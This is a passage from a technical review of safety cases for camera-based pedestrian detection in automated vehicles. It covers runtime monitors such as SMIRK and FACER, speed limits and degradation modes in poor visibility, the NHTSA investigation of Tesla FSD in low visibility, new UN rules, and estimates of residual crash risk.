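This kind of monitor cannot protect an individual pedestrian. A car at 60 km/h travels 67 metres while the buffer fills, and one firefighter in one of 120 images changes the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance by less than 0.01. The method is better suited to detecting changes such as a lens getting dirty over weeks or a fleet starting to drive in a new city.

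### SMIRK, a monitor with a published safety case

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* includes unusually detailed results for the monitor in SMIRK, the simulated emergency braking system. The ODD is deliberately easy: a country road on a clear day, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian. The system works in five steps:

1. The radar detects an object, and the software calculates the time to collision from the current speeds. If it is under four seconds, the next step begins.
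2. A YOLOv5 detector looks for a pedestrian in the latest camera image.
3. If it finds one, an autoencoder checks whether the contents of the box resemble the training data.
4. A set of rules rejects physical impossibilities, such as a pedestrian in mid-air.
5. If the detection passes every check, the car brakes with full force.

To meet its two safety requirements, the recognition component must identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios once the time to collision falls below four seconds, and must reject false positives that do not resemble the training data.

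An alarm from this autoencoder *prevents* braking, so the monitor can remove ghost detections but cannot recover a pedestrian the detector missed. Each pedestrian it wrongly rejects becomes another miss. The developers chose this design because SMIRK assists a human driver, who can brake if the system misses someone but can hardly counteract sudden braking for a ghost. The same design would be much harder to justify in a car without a driver. Even if the detector found the firefighter, the autoencoder might reject the detection as unfamiliar and prevent braking.

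The autoencoder compresses its input to 1,024 numbers and rejects a box if the mean squared error exceeds 0.004. The developers chose this threshold to reject about as many samples as there were known outliers in their validation images. A carmaker could not copy this rule directly, because nobody knows how many outliers will appear on a real street.

SMIRK's developers first gave the autoencoder the whole image. It recognised nightfall and heavy fog, so it could have served as an ODD monitor, but a single strange object barely changed the reconstruction error. They then tried three ways of cutting out the detected object, and stretching the contents of its bounding box to the average proportions of a pedestrian worked best. The check remained unreliable at close range, where they had few training images, so SMIRK skips it for objects less than ten metres away.

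The developers tested the detector with and without the autoencoder on two sets of images. The internal test set contained two pedestrian models, cones and spheres. The verification set, which a separate team used for the final test, contained cubes and pyramids as well as the businesswoman, the boy and the construction worker. These are the results within 80 metres:

| Images | False positives, no monitor | False positives, with monitor | Missed pedestrians, no monitor | Missed pedestrians, with monitor |
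|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal test | 444 | 13 | 173 | 193 |
| Verification | 330 | 23 | 210 | 2,972 |

The monitor appears worthwhile in the internal test, where it removed 431 false positives but added 20 misses. It rejected every cone and sphere, and the 13 remaining false positives were misplaced boxes on pedestrians. Without the monitor, SMIRK would have failed its requirement of at most one false positive per 1,000 images.

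In the verification test, by contrast, the monitor added nine misses for each false positive it removed. All 2,762 additional misses were of pedestrians within 50 metres of the car, and 2,546 were of the construction worker. The detector alone missed him in 0.08% of the images, but SMIRK missed him in 3.8% with the monitor. The developers had trained the autoencoder on two men and a woman in ordinary clothes, and his work clothes presumably differed too much from the training images.

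The developers concluded that SMIRK met all its requirements. The miss rate within 50 metres rose from 0.18% to 3.2%, still below the permitted 7%. The written requirement also allows two or more misses in at most 1% of five-image sequences. With the monitor, 2.3% of sequences exceeded one miss, but the results table applies a limit of 3% instead of 1%. The published account of known weaknesses covers partly visible pedestrians, distant children and the autoencoder's trouble at close range, but not the construction worker.

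Another design decision could make a wrong rejection worse. Once the autoencoder has rejected an object, SMIRK keeps treating it as an anomaly, whatever later images show. If the first image of the construction worker fails the check, the car does not brake for him at all. Without this rule, SMIRK would check him again in the next image, a tenth of a second later.

The system tests showed none of these problems. In 25 scenarios with a pedestrian on a collision course, SMIRK started to brake at the first opportunity every time, and avoided 23 collisions. In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian started 15 metres ahead, and the car slowed from 11 to 3.1 metres per second before impact. In the other, the pedestrian started 20 metres ahead and ran towards the car, which slowed only from 16.00 to 15.99 metres per second. The car and pedestrian took about a second to meet, so full braking from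 the first image should have slowed the car much more. The published results do not explain the difference. In 13 scenarios with simple shapes, SMIRK never braked. The developers repeated the scenarios with random changes of up to 10%, again successfully. But 25 scenarios are too few to reveal a failure that occurs in 4% of cases, especially since only four included the construction worker.

All the out-of-distribution objects in these tests were simple geometric shapes in a simulator. The developers had already included cylinders in the development data, so a smooth cone was only moderately new. They also gave every shape the same simple radar signature. They note that their simulated scenes contain only what they script, which makes the examples of "not a pedestrian" very uniform, and they consider it an open question how to specify such examples for synthetic data. Gauerhof's detector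 mistook statues, trees and posts for people on a real street, and an autoencoder trained on pedestrians might well accept a statue too.

The developers also found that people easily misread the results, because a misplaced box on a real pedestrian counts as a false positive. They recommend teaching staff what the numbers mean, and they reserve the term "ghost braking" for wrong braking by the whole system.

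### FACER, a monitor of internal features

Christoph Schorn and Gauerhof at Bosch developed FACER (feature activation consistency checker). Each layer of a detector produces a set of feature maps, which are grids of numbers. FACER adds up the numbers in each map, which gives a list of 2,966 values per image for the detector in Gauerhof's study. It subtracts each value's average over normal images and divides the result by the standard deviation. A small second network then classifies the list as normal or anomalous. The detector needs no retraining.

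The small network has to learn from examples of anomalies, so the researchers made some by corrupting normal images with noise, blur, pixelation, and changes in contrast and brightness. They measured performance by the AUROC, the probability that a random anomalous image gets a higher anomaly score than a random normal one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

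In earlier tests on image classifiers, FACER was almost perfect at recognising every corruption it had trained on, but its results on unfamiliar ones varied. When training left out one of four similar kinds of noise, the AUROC stayed at 0.999 or higher, but when it left out brightness, the AUROC fell to between 0.64 and 0.73. Training on blur alone and testing on noise mostly gave values close to zero, which means FACER rated the noisy images as *more* normal than the originals. Blur removes fine detail and noise adds it, and FACER had learned to treat missing detail as the anomaly.

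For the pedestrian detector, the researchers covered random parts of JAAD images with boxes that were either plain grey or filled with noise. The log-average miss rate was 29.0% without boxes, 35.5% with grey boxes and 98.0% with noisy ones. The noise seemed to disturb detection even far from the boxes, which is worrying because a poster or a printed T-shirt could have a similar pattern. FACER separated the images with grey boxes from normal ones perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00. Its AUROC was 0.90 on Cityscapes images, which neither network had seen in training.

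The published results for erased boxes cover only grey boxes, which degraded the detector much less. FACER flagged them perfectly although the miss rate rose by just 6.5 percentage points, and part of that rise is unavoidable when a box hides a person. For Cityscapes, the study reports how well FACER recognised the images as foreign, but not how many pedestrians the detector missed in them. If the detector worked well on these images, the alarms would be unnecessary.

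### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

The main objection to monitors that look for unusual inputs is that they don't directly detect wrong outputs. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that catching wrong outputs is a monitor's real task. A monitor for unusual inputs wastes driving time when it raises an alarm about an unusual image that the network got right, and it is not designed to catch the network's errors on ordinary images.

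They also consider "out-of-distribution" too vague to test against. In their example, a network sorts small photographs into ten classes, such as cats and trucks. As the images get brighter, its accuracy drops from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. There is no obvious point at which the images stop belonging to the original distribution.

Even a perfect detector of unusual images may achieve little, as the first of these steps shows. Suppose a monitor rejects every brightened image and accepts every original, and there are 1,000 of each. The network makes 196 errors on the brightened images and 63 on the originals, so the monitor catches 76% of all errors, but 804 of its 1,000 alarms are for correct outputs. If only one image in 100 is brightened, which is closer to the situation on a road, the same monitor catches 3% of the errors, because nearly all of them occur in original images.

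Guérin and colleagues simulated such perfect detectors for 27 combinations of image sets and two network designs. When the unusual images belonged to classes the network had not been trained on, the perfect detector still missed more than 7% of the errors in most cases. It did worse with altered images. They then compared six real monitors and found that the ranking depended on whether they counted errors caught or unusual images caught. Outside-the-Box, for example, was clearly the most cautious only when they counted errors.

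Their remedy is to score a monitor by the errors it catches, which requires only labelled images and the network's outputs. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set thresholds, uses the same criterion. Guérin and colleagues also applied the idea to training. When they removed the images the network got wrong before fitting the Outside-the-Box monitor, the share of errors the monitor caught rose from 75% to 77%, with hardly any loss of precision.

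The objection is convincing as a criticism of how researchers compare monitors, but unusual inputs still matter to a safety case. If a car encounters a kind of image that the tests did not cover, the developers have no evidence about the miss rate on such images, so caution is reasonable even if the detector is right. A score based on errors is also limited, because it covers only errors that occur in the labelled images. A safety case therefore needs to address both unusual inputs and detector errors, with separate claims for each.

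Scoring by errors also takes a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor catches at least 90% of missed pedestrians, a developer needs 29 independent misses, and the monitor must raise an alarm for every one. If the detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000, the developer has to test the detector on about 29,000 pedestrians to get 29 misses.

### What counts as an error on the road

Guérin and colleagues worked with classifiers, which give one answer per image. A pedestrian detector can find four people in an image and miss a fifth, so someone has to decide which images count as dangerous. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a study of aircraft landing, uses three measures for detectors. The safety gain is the share of dangerous images that the monitor rejects, the residual hazard is the share of dangerous images it accepts, and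 the availability cost is the share of safe images it rejects.

For SMIRK's boxes in the verification test, with false positives treated as the danger, the safety gain is 93% and the availability cost is 1.8%. The availability cost, though low, consists of pedestrians the car will not brake for. These measures make sense only if the response to an alarm is safe.

Testing what happens to the whole car is more informative. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) does this for pedestrian avoidance in CARLA. The monitor raises an alarm if the contrast is too low or the detections are inconsistent, and the car then stops at once. Because a simulator can replay the same episode with and without the monitor, the researchers can count the collisions it prevents and measure the driving time lost. A correct alarm gets no credit in such a test if it comes too late.

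*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) trains a monitor to predict directly whether a detector has missed a person. The monitor compares the detector's features with those of a foundation model, a large network trained on a very broad range of data. This comparison is meant to reveal cases where the detector is wrong about the scene even though its features look normal. For a firefighter, this is more promising than SMIRK's autoencoder, because the foundation model's training data probably included pictures of firefighters. If the car's computer is fast enough to run the foundation model, a developer should also consider using it to detect pedestrians itself.

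*LFA* (2026) also concerns camera-based detectors and uses features from several of their layers. *TRIM* (2026) tracks how the internal activity of a laser-based detector changes over successive scans. On nuScenes, it recognised missed objects better than an otherwise identical monitor that used one scan at a time. Using successive scans suits the problem well because the dangerous misses are those that last several scans.

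False alarms remain the hardest constraint. *EvoEye* (2026) tests monitors that warn of unsafe driving situations while allowing false alarms in only 1% of safe frames. Under this limit, a conventional monitor based on time to collision caught none of the unsafe frames in one test setting and 1.6% in another. The study's own monitor, which combines several signals, did better. Even when it had to give ten warnings in a row before an alarm counted, it recognised 34.7% of the unsafe scenarios. At 30 frames per second, this requirement adds only about a third of a second of delay, but it makes the monitor miss many scenarios it would otherwise detect.

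A monitor can also compare the outputs of different sensors. In a simulation described in *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022), a car drives towards a deer that the camera and the laser scanner both fail to detect. The radar detects it, and the monitor raises an alarm because the sensors disagree. In ten runs with different light and weather, it did so 7.5 seconds before the collision on average, without a false alarm. But when the deer stood outside the radar's field of view, no sensor detected it, so their outputs matched and the monitor raised no alarm. Fog in front of the camera and ice on the radar could cause the same failure with a pedestrian.

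## Restricting how the vehicle drives when the environment does not match

An alarm from a monitor lowers the risk only if the vehicle then drives differently. In the 2018 safety case, Gauerhof and her Bosch colleagues have the vehicle switch to a degradation mode that depends on how reliable its model of its surroundings is. A reliable model lets the planning software choose from a wide range of paths, while a less reliable one requires it to drive defensively, for example by keeping a larger distance. Gauerhof and her colleagues list the transitions between modes as a separate measure that keeps the driving continuous. They give an object with a low confidence score as an example of a trigger, but do not otherwise specify what triggers a transition or how quickly the vehicle must complete it.

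### How fast the vehicle may drive

Cautious driving mostly means driving slowly enough to stop within the distance at which the detector reliably finds people. For a car with speed $v$, reaction time $t$ and braking deceleration $a$, the stopping distance is

$$d=vt+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Solving for the speed gives

$$v=a\left(\sqrt{t^2+\frac{2d}{a}}-t\right)$$

Suppose the car reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s². If the detector is reliable up to 40 metres, the car can drive at up to 19.1 m/s, or about 69 km/h, and still stop within that distance. If fog halves the range to 20 metres, the limit drops to 12.8 m/s, or about 46 km/h. At that speed, the car travels 6.4 metres before it starts to brake and 13.6 metres while braking.

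The example assumes a straight, level road with good grip and brakes that reach full force immediately after the reaction time. It also assumes that the pedestrian is in full view from the edge of the range and is not moving towards the car. The car stops right in front of the person, with no margin. The limits fall quickly if the car reacts or brakes more slowly:

| Reliable range | 0.5 s, 6 m/s² | 1 s, 6 m/s² | 0.5 s, 3 m/s² |
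|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 69 km/h | 60 km/h | 51 km/h |
| 20 m | 46 km/h | 38 km/h | 34 km/h |

Fog often comes with a wet road, so range and grip can get worse together. The car may then have to slow from 69 to 34 km/h, compared with 46 km/h in fog on a dry road. Parked cars also shorten the usable range in any weather. If someone could step out from between them 10 metres ahead, the limit is 30 km/h.

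The reliable range is the hardest input to establish. The car cannot measure it while driving, because that would require a record of the pedestrians it missed. Developers have to work it out beforehand from labelled images for each condition, and the car then looks up the value for the visibility it measures. That value applies only to pedestrians like those in the images, so a speed limit based on it does not protect a firefighter whom the detector always misses.

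### Four modes and the transitions between them

A state machine is a set of modes with rules for switching between them. In an invented example, this car has a normal mode limited to 69 km/h, a cautious mode limited to 46 km/h, a request for the driver to take over, and a stop in a safe place.

| Transition | Trigger | How fast | Protection against rapid switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal to cautious | Reliable range below 45 m | Start slowing within 0.5 s | Cautious mode lasts at least 30 s |
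| Cautious to normal | Reliable range above 55 m | No deadline | Range must stay above 55 m for 30 s |
| Normal or cautious to handover | End of the ODD ahead, driver available | At least 60 s before the boundary | Request stays active until the driver takes over or the car stops |
| Handover to stop | Driver does not respond | At least 20 s before the boundary | No return to automated driving during the stop |
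| Cautious to stop | Reliable range below 20 m | Immediately | Restart only after a check that conditions are back within the ODD |

The first transition is urgent because the car has to slow down before a pedestrian appears. If the range suddenly drops from 40 to 20 metres and a pedestrian is standing 20 metres ahead, a car travelling at 69 km/h hits that person at 56 km/h even with full braking.

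Gentle braking at 2 m/s² takes 3.2 seconds and 50 metres to slow the car from 69 to 46 km/h, and shortens the stopping distance by five to seven metres per second. This is fast enough when fog thickens gradually and reduces the range by up to five metres per second. The threshold is 45 metres instead of 40 to allow for the half-second delay. Low sun after a bend can halve the range at once, so the car has to either brake harder or drive too fast for its range for about three seconds.

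The ODD monitor described earlier, which waits for three readings one second apart, would be too slow for this transition. It takes two to three seconds to raise an alarm, and at 69 km/h the car travels 38 to 57 metres in that time.

Patchy fog can make the range fluctuate around 45 metres. To avoid braking and accelerating repeatedly when this happens, the car uses two separate thresholds, as in that monitor, and stays in cautious mode for a minimum time. It enters cautious mode quickly and leaves it slowly, because leaving too early is more dangerous than leaving too late.

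### Inside and outside the ODD

These modes determine how the car drives. A second question is whether the automated function should be driving at all. Birch, Blackburn and colleagues (2020), in *A Structured Argument for Assuring Safety of the Intended Functionality (SOTIF)*, present a state machine for this from the MISRA consortium, which publishes safety guidelines for the car industry. It has four states:

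| | Inside the ODD | Outside the ODD |
|---|---|---|
| **Function active** | State 1 | State 2 |
| **Function inactive** | State 3 | State 4 |

The example is a function that drives the car in highway traffic jams, in clear weather and behind another vehicle. The driver starts the journey on an ordinary road (state 4), joins a queue on the highway (state 3) and switches the function on (state 1). If the driver takes back control before leaving the highway, the car returns through state 3 to state 4.

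If visibility suddenly drops, the car instead passes through state 2, in which the function is driving in conditions it was not built for. Birch and colleagues propose several safety claims for this case. The function must detect in time that it has left the ODD and then take a suitable action, such as handing control to an alert driver or reaching a "minimal risk condition", typically a standstill where the car endangers as few people as possible. The function must also never cause the car to leave the ODD, for example by steering it off the highway.

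A further claim is that common, predictable conditions, such as a change in the weather, will not regularly force the function to hand back control. A car that hands over control on every foggy morning in a foggy region would violate this claim, even if each handover went smoothly. Developers would have to improve the function or stop offering it on such mornings.

The normal and cautious modes can both belong to state 1, because visibility can get worse without the vehicle leaving the ODD. The Uber car in Tempe was also in state 1 when it hit the pedestrian. Birch and colleagues cover such cases with a separate claim that hazards in state 1 pose no unreasonable risk, and most of the evidence about the detector belongs under that claim.

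*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) adopts the same four states for autonomous systems in general, including ships and drones. It calls the described environment the "operational domain model". It also lists direct jumps that Birch and colleagues leave out, such as from state 3 to state 2, in which the function would switch on at the moment the vehicle leaves the domain. SACE says this should never happen and would indicate a system error. Ibrahim Habli is an author of both documents, so SACE is not independent support for Birch and colleagues' work.

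SACE also requires developers to examine four situations at the boundary: approaching it from inside, crossing it, approaching it from outside, and re-entering. In each, the system might recognise the boundary too early or too late, recognise it by mistake, miss it, or keep its conclusion for too short or too long a time. To address rapid switching between inside and outside, which they call "flip-flopping", Hawkins and colleagues suggest treating the system as outside for a minimum period and setting the thresholds so that it recognises an exit early.

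A vehicle often has to rely on a substitute measurement. In one SACE example, an ODD sets a maximum rainfall, and the car uses the point at which its wipers switch to rapid wiping. This is acceptable because the wipers speed up before the rain reaches the limit, so the car will sometimes leave automated mode when it could have continued. For a pedestrian detector, developers would also have to show that the rainfall limit itself is low enough for the detector to work.

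### Handing over to a driver

A handover takes longer than a driver's reaction time, because the driver first has to understand the situation. SACE cites experiments in which drivers needed around 35 seconds to stabilise the steering of an automated car. At 69 km/h, a car travels about 670 metres in that time. A handover can therefore work for the end of a motorway, which a map shows in advance, but not as the first response to a sudden fog bank, where the car has to slow down by itself while the driver gets ready.

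Handover has other weaknesses. People are poor at monitoring a system that rarely needs intervention, and they lose practice when they seldom drive. Handover requests also tend to come in difficult conditions, when skill matters most. A driver who misunderstands what the car is doing may take over from a system that was behaving safely, and it may be unclear whether the driver or the car is in control. Hawkins and colleagues accept that if nobody can take over, continuing in autonomous mode outside the domain may be the safest option.

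The handover rules also depend on the level of automation. At Level 3 on the scale of the engineering association SAE, a driver must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4, the system must cope without the driver within its ODD. According to *Code of Practice for the Development of Automated Driving Functions* (Cao, Griffon and colleagues, 2021), a guide from the European research project L3Pilot, the fallback for a Level 3 function may be very simple. The guide still recommends defining what the car does if the driver fails to respond. A Level 4 function needs such a fallback by definition.

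### Stopping safely

The L3Pilot guide calls this fallback a minimal risk manoeuvre and asks developers to define when it starts, when it ends and what final condition the car should reach. The manoeuvre should suit the situation and take other traffic into account, so stopping in the lane is only one of several options.

Cao and colleagues note that the car needs the manoeuvre when the function has reached its limits, so some of the usual sensor information may be missing. They ask developers to compare what the sensors can still provide with what the manoeuvre requires, and suggest redundancy as one way to make up the difference. In the fog example, a gentle stop from 46 km/h covers 41 metres, about twice the detector's reliable range. The car cannot check the whole path before it starts braking, so the detector has to keep working until the car has stopped.

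A safe place to stop may also be some distance away. With a reliable range of only 5 metres, the car could drive at 19 km/h and reach a lay-by 200 metres ahead in less than 40 seconds. On a quiet city street, this is probably better than blocking the lane. On a motorway, other drivers may not expect such a slow vehicle in fog, so developers would have to compare the risk of driving slowly with that of stopping.

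### The safe response depends on the function

SMIRK, the simulated emergency brake, does not have to brake for a rejected detection because a human is driving. An automated vehicle has no human driver as a backup, but it can slow down when a detection is in doubt. Driving one kilometre at 46 instead of 69 km/h takes only 26 seconds longer and reduces the car's kinetic energy by more than half.

A developer who reuses a driver-assistance emergency brake in an automated vehicle has to reconsider what happens after each alarm. Gauerhof and her colleagues call for a review of established driver-assistance systems before carmakers use them in automated driving. The safety case should name both the monitor and the response to an alarm.

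### The harm of needless stops

The 2018 safety case lists two hazards for pedestrian detection, late or missing braking and needless emergency braking. Suppose a car doing 69 km/h needlessly brakes at 6 m/s², with another car one second behind. If the second driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, the second car hits the first while going about 32 km/h faster. If the first car slows at 2 m/s² instead, the second driver has enough room.

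The vehicle's response should match how certain and urgent the alarm is. A monitor with one false alarm per hour delays passengers by about ten seconds per hour if each alarm leads to 30 seconds of cautious driving. The same monitor would be unacceptable on a motorway if each alarm led to a stop in the lane.

Two fatal crashes show the danger of being stopped in traffic. *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on* (Lambert, 2026) reports that a Tesla was stopped on a freeway in Mesa with its driver assistance engaged when another vehicle hit it from behind. *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway was using FSD/Autopilot* (Lambert, 2026) describes a similar death in Florida a few weeks earlier, in which state troopers could not say why the car had stopped. Neither crash is therefore evidence that a degradation mode stopped the car.

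Short, unexpected braking seems to be less dangerous. According to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026), the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) closed the investigation on 2 July 2026 because the demonstrated hazard was low. The decision concerned unexpected deceleration in particular Tesla vehicles, so a carmaker cannot use it to justify frequent full stops.

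### The investigation of Tesla in poor visibility

NHTSA is also investigating the opposite problem, a system that may detect poor visibility too late. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that steers and brakes but requires constant supervision. It relies only on cameras. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it introduced a "degradation detection system" to detect when visibility was too poor for the cameras and warn the driver. In the terms used here, this is a monitor that triggers a handover.

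NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024, citing four crashes. On 18 March 2026, it upgraded the evaluation to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. NHTSA's opening document for the analysis, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), reports nine crashes, with one death and one injury. The person who died was a pedestrian, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*.

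In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare and airborne particles, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. These crashes are direct evidence only of missed vehicles, but glare that hides a car from the cameras would probably hide a pedestrian too.

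Tesla began developing an update to the degradation detection system on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash and seven months after the crash happened. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. In its closing document for the preliminary evaluation, NHTSA says it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. In the opening document, NHTSA extends its concern to the updated system.

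The documents do not include how far the cars drove in poor visibility, so a failure rate cannot be calculated from the nine crashes. NHTSA also believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting. An engineering analysis often comes before a recall, as Jalopnik notes, but it is not a finding that the vehicles have a defect.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July with answers due by 12 August, asks for the timing of each step:

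- from the moment an obscuring condition comes into view until the system recognises it
- from recognition until the system decides to stay engaged or to disengage
- from first detection until the driver gets an alert
- from the alert until the system disengages

It also measures whether the car brakes or steers before the system disengages. A safety case for any handover needs the same measurements. If the alert comes two seconds before the system disengages, a supervising driver may have no realistic chance to respond.

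In the letter, NHTSA also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. A less prominent alert may annoy drivers less, but they may also miss it more easily. The agency also asks what Tesla changed to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes affected the rate of missed detections. The answers would show whether Tesla had reduced one hazard by increasing the other.

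A driver who believes that the system works in all conditions has little reason to prepare for a handover in fog. NHTSA asks Tesla to justify public statements, including a post by its chief executive, Elon Musk, that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions".

### New international rules

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum for vehicle standards adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. They include a global technical regulation and UN Regulation No. 185, under which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that the rules take effect in January 2027. Countries have six months to block Regulation No. 185, according to a United Nations notice (2026).

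According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the global technical regulation requires a safety case; virtual, track and road tests; and monitoring after the vehicles are on sale. The manufacturer must show that the system can safely perform the entire driving task. A driver-assistance system such as FSD is a different kind of product because it depends on supervision.

According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026), the central principle of the January draft is that a system must drive at least as well as a competent and careful human. This is a useful test for degradation modes. A careful driver slows down in fog before any pedestrian appears, but also avoids stopping in a motorway lane if a safer place is within reach.

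The terminology for the final stop is also changing. An amendment from May 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". The new wording emphasises the condition the vehicle reaches, and "mitigated" is a weaker claim than "minimal". This suits a car that has to stop in a lane because it cannot reach the hard shoulder. An accompanying guidance document, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, covers how to define an ODD and what counts as a mitigated risk condition.

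National rules may be more specific than the global regulation. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that China is preparing mandatory standards for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, with more detailed technical requirements and stronger requirements for training and informing users.

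## Combining the evidence into one estimate of remaining risk

To judge the remaining risk, a developer has to combine the results of a similarity evaluation, a detector test, a monitor test and a trial of cautious driving. One way is to take a fixed number of encounters with pedestrians and count how many people are still in danger after each stage.

### Following 10,000 encounters

In an invented example, a car meets 10,000 pedestrians, and 100 of these encounters lie outside the developers' description of the environment. The detector misses 30 of the 100 people. A monitor flags 24 of the 30 misses, and cautious driving prevents harm in 90% of the flagged cases. That leaves 2.4 flagged cases and 6 unflagged ones, or 8.4 in total. As a formula,

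$$R=N\,u\,m\,(1-f\,e)$$

where $N$ is the number of encounters, $u$ the share outside the description, $m$ the share of those people whom the detector misses, $f$ the share of misses that the monitor flags, and $e$ the share of flagged cases in which cautious driving prevents harm. Changing one number at a time shows which of them matter most:

| Change | Cases left |
|---|---|
| None | 8.4 |
| Cautious driving prevents harm in every flagged case | 6.0 |
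| The detector misses 15 people instead of 30 | 4.2 |
| The monitor flags every miss | 3.0 |
| 200 encounters lie outside the description instead of 100 | 16.8 |
| The monitor flags only 12 misses | 19.2 |

The estimate counts every unflagged miss as harmful, although many of the missed pedestrians will never step into the car's path. It also leaves out the 9,900 encounters that fit the description. If the detector misses 0.2% of the pedestrians in those encounters, and the monitor and the cautious driving work as well there as they do outside the description, those encounters add about 5.5 cases.

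The multiplication is exact as long as each rate describes the cases left over from the previous stage. So $f$ has to be the share of misses that the monitor flags *among people outside the description*, and developers rarely have that number. They measure the monitor on labelled images, which mostly show people the description covers. A monitor that flags 80% of misses on those images may flag only 40% among people outside the description if it fails on the same kinds of people as the detector, for example because both were trained on the same images. The last row of the table shows this case.

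The 90% for cautious driving can be wrong for the same reason. Driving slowly gives the detector more time, which only helps if it eventually finds the person. Suppose 8 of the 24 flagged pedestrians are firefighters whom the detector misses at any distance, and slow driving saves only 30% of them, mostly because they jump aside. Then 5.6 firefighters, 1.6 other flagged pedestrians and the 6 unflagged ones remain in danger, for a total of 13.2 people instead of 8.4.

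A coverage of 40% is plausible. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* reports tests of a detector for aircraft landing that made errors on 20.2% of ordinary images. Adding two monitors, one for the operating conditions and one for unusual images, lowered the share of uncaught errors to 12.7%. The pair caught about 37% of the errors, but it also rejected many images that the detector had handled correctly.

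### When several parts fail together

Engineers have a strong incentive to treat failures as independent, because independent parts need much less testing. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe the safety work behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In a simplified example, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 people. Werling and colleagues estimate failure probabilities of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the failures are independent, the probability that at least two sensors fail together is about

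$$p_1p_2+p_1p_3+p_2p_3\approx 1.1\times10^{-5}$$

A developer who tested only the complete system would need about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate, a hundred times as many encounters.

A single common cause of sensor failure can make this estimate much too low. Suppose one encounter in 10,000 takes place in freezing fog that disables both camera and radar, as in the Bosch example. Two of the three sensors fail in each of those encounters, which adds $10^{-4}$ to the risk, about nine times the original estimate. A sample of 1,000 encounters has a 90% chance of containing no such case, so the test data would probably not reveal the problem. Werling and colleagues call the calculation that assumes independence a first analysis, and their framework has a separate step for dependent performance.

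For two parts that each fail with probability $p$, and whose failures have correlation $\rho$, the probability that both fail is

$$P(\text{both})=p^2+\rho\,p(1-p)$$

If two parts each fail once in 1,000 encounters and their failures are independent, they fail together once in a million encounters. A correlation of 0.01 raises this rate to 11 in a million, and a correlation of 0.6 raises it to about 600 in a million. As individual failures become rarer, the rate of joint failure depends more on the correlation.

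*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) measured such correlations for networks that classify small images. Even networks with different designs, training data and starting weights had correlations close to 0.60. A special training method could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks worse. Giving each network a different view of the same object, as a stand-in for different sensors, worked better, but the networks were still far from independent. The 0.60 may not carry over to a car, because the datasets were simple academic ones and the networks made far more errors than a road-ready detector should, but it does show that training networks separately doesn't guarantee independence.

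*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) is more optimistic. Validating a whole system would take more than a billion hours of driving, so the paper proposes three subsystems that use different technologies and decide by majority. If each makes a given type of mistake with probability at most $p$, the majority is wrong with probability at most $3cp^2$, where $c$ allows for some dependence. Fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and laser scanners, but the paper considers near-independence likely because it treats missed objects and ghosts separately. The scheme depends on $c$ being small, but $c$ would be about 600 in the example with a correlation of 0.6.

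*Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) gives a sensible rule for the burden of proof. Errors that are close together in time are probably correlated, so developers without strong arguments that the errors are independent should show that the system is safe even if they are correlated.

*Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023) describes a further difficulty with software supervisors in general, which also applies to monitors. If developers could define the conditions in which the supervisor should step in, they could have built the main system to handle them. A supervisor therefore helps against unforeseen conditions only if it relies on a fundamentally different model. This is a reason to prefer monitors that use outside knowledge, as in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, over those that use only signals from inside the detector.

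### From missed frames to crashes

A detector test counts errors in single images, while a safety target limits crashes. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, connect the two. For each dangerous driving situation $i$, they work out which sequences of detection errors could cause a crash. The probability of a crash due to detection errors is then at most

$$\sum_i P(\text{situation}_i)\,P(\text{errors}_i\mid\text{situation}_i)\,P(\text{crash}\mid\text{both})+\text{residual}$$

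The residual stands for crashes in situations that nobody listed.

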